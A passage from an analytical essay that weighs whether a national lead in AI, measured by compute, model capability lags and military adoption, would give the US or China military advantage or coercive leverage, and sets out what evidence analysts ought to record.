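The case for applying these findings to AI is strongest for compute, which resembles the inputs in CINC and has the same faults. Compute could become a poor guide to strength even faster than steel did, since Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics chip match the capability of a frontier model within a year of its release. A state can therefore get last year's capability with a small fraction of the chips it took then.

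The best argument against applying the historical record to AI is that AI might supply the skill that the old indices missed. If armies with superior resources have lost because their officers planned badly and reacted slowly, a machine that plans well and reacts quickly could remove that weakness. A rich state with a mediocre army would benefit most. The usual finding, that technology helps only those with the skill to use it, would then be a poor guide, because the technology would supply the skill. Maven, which let 20 people do the work of 2,000, is a small example.

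Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue nearly the opposite in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). As AI makes prediction easier, the things used alongside it become more valuable, above all good data and human judgment about what to aim for. Wartime data is bad, and an enemy will try to make it worse. An army that relies on AI might therefore need better people and a better organization than before. Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about systems that mostly classified and predicted. Newer systems can carry out long tasks by themselves, which weakens the argument about execution. It still seems right about aims, because no planning system can determine how much a government should sacrifice for a distant island.

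AI might also open a gap wider than any in the data. A seven-month lag is a 2.4-fold gap in capability if capability doubles every 5.5 months, and a 128-fold gap if it doubles every month. If AI systems sped up AI research that much, the same lag in months would become a far larger difference in what the two sides could do. We can't use regressions fitted to ordinary wars to predict what would happen then.

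Chinese models have so far lagged US models by four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, and individual models have held the lead only briefly. By Epoch AI's count, GPT-4 led for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Observers disagree about whether the gap between the two countries is narrowing or widening. *China closes the technology gap with the US* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins, who called the gap "narrow and fragile", but according to the headline of *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026), Chinese models may be falling up to nine months behind.

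A state that expected a rival to gain a runaway lead in AI would also have a reason to act before that happened. This is the preventive motive in Fearon's commitment problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states would sabotage a competitor's AI project to stop it from winning a monopoly. If so, a very large lead might never develop, or might develop only after a conflict.

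The findings on concessions probably apply to an AI lead better than the findings on who wins wars. Whether a target gives way depends on what it would lose and what it expects to happen next, and a new weapon changes neither very much. But AI could easily affect the odds in battle differently from any earlier technology. A state with an overwhelming AI advantage might then be able to take what it wanted by force even though its threats still failed, as Soviet threats against Finland did.

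### What to record

An analyst studying whether an AI lead produces leverage should first keep the different measures separate. That means not putting a ratio of benchmark scores into a formula that expects a ratio of power, or treating a count of chips as a measure of military force. Any estimate of how far one side lags should include its date and the tests used.

It would be more useful to record, for both countries, when a developer finished a model and when a military unit first used it in an exercise or operation. Results against an opponent free to adapt deserve more weight than results from a scripted test. Beliefs should be recorded separately, with a date before the crisis ends. Good evidence of them would include a rival's planning documents, its purchases of countermeasures and what its officials say in private, if that becomes known. Public statements are weaker evidence because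 governments have reasons to exaggerate or play down capabilities.

The record should also cover quiet requests and concessions, which the crisis datasets miss.

We would learn very slowly from war outcomes alone. Suppose one forecaster gives the leader a 0.59 chance of winning each war, and another correctly gives it 0.77. The second forecaster's log loss is lower by only about 0.07 per war on average, so it would take around 40 wars for the results to favor the better forecast by 20 to one. Analysts don't have to wait for wars to check how long armed forces take to field a new model and how rivals respond to what they see.
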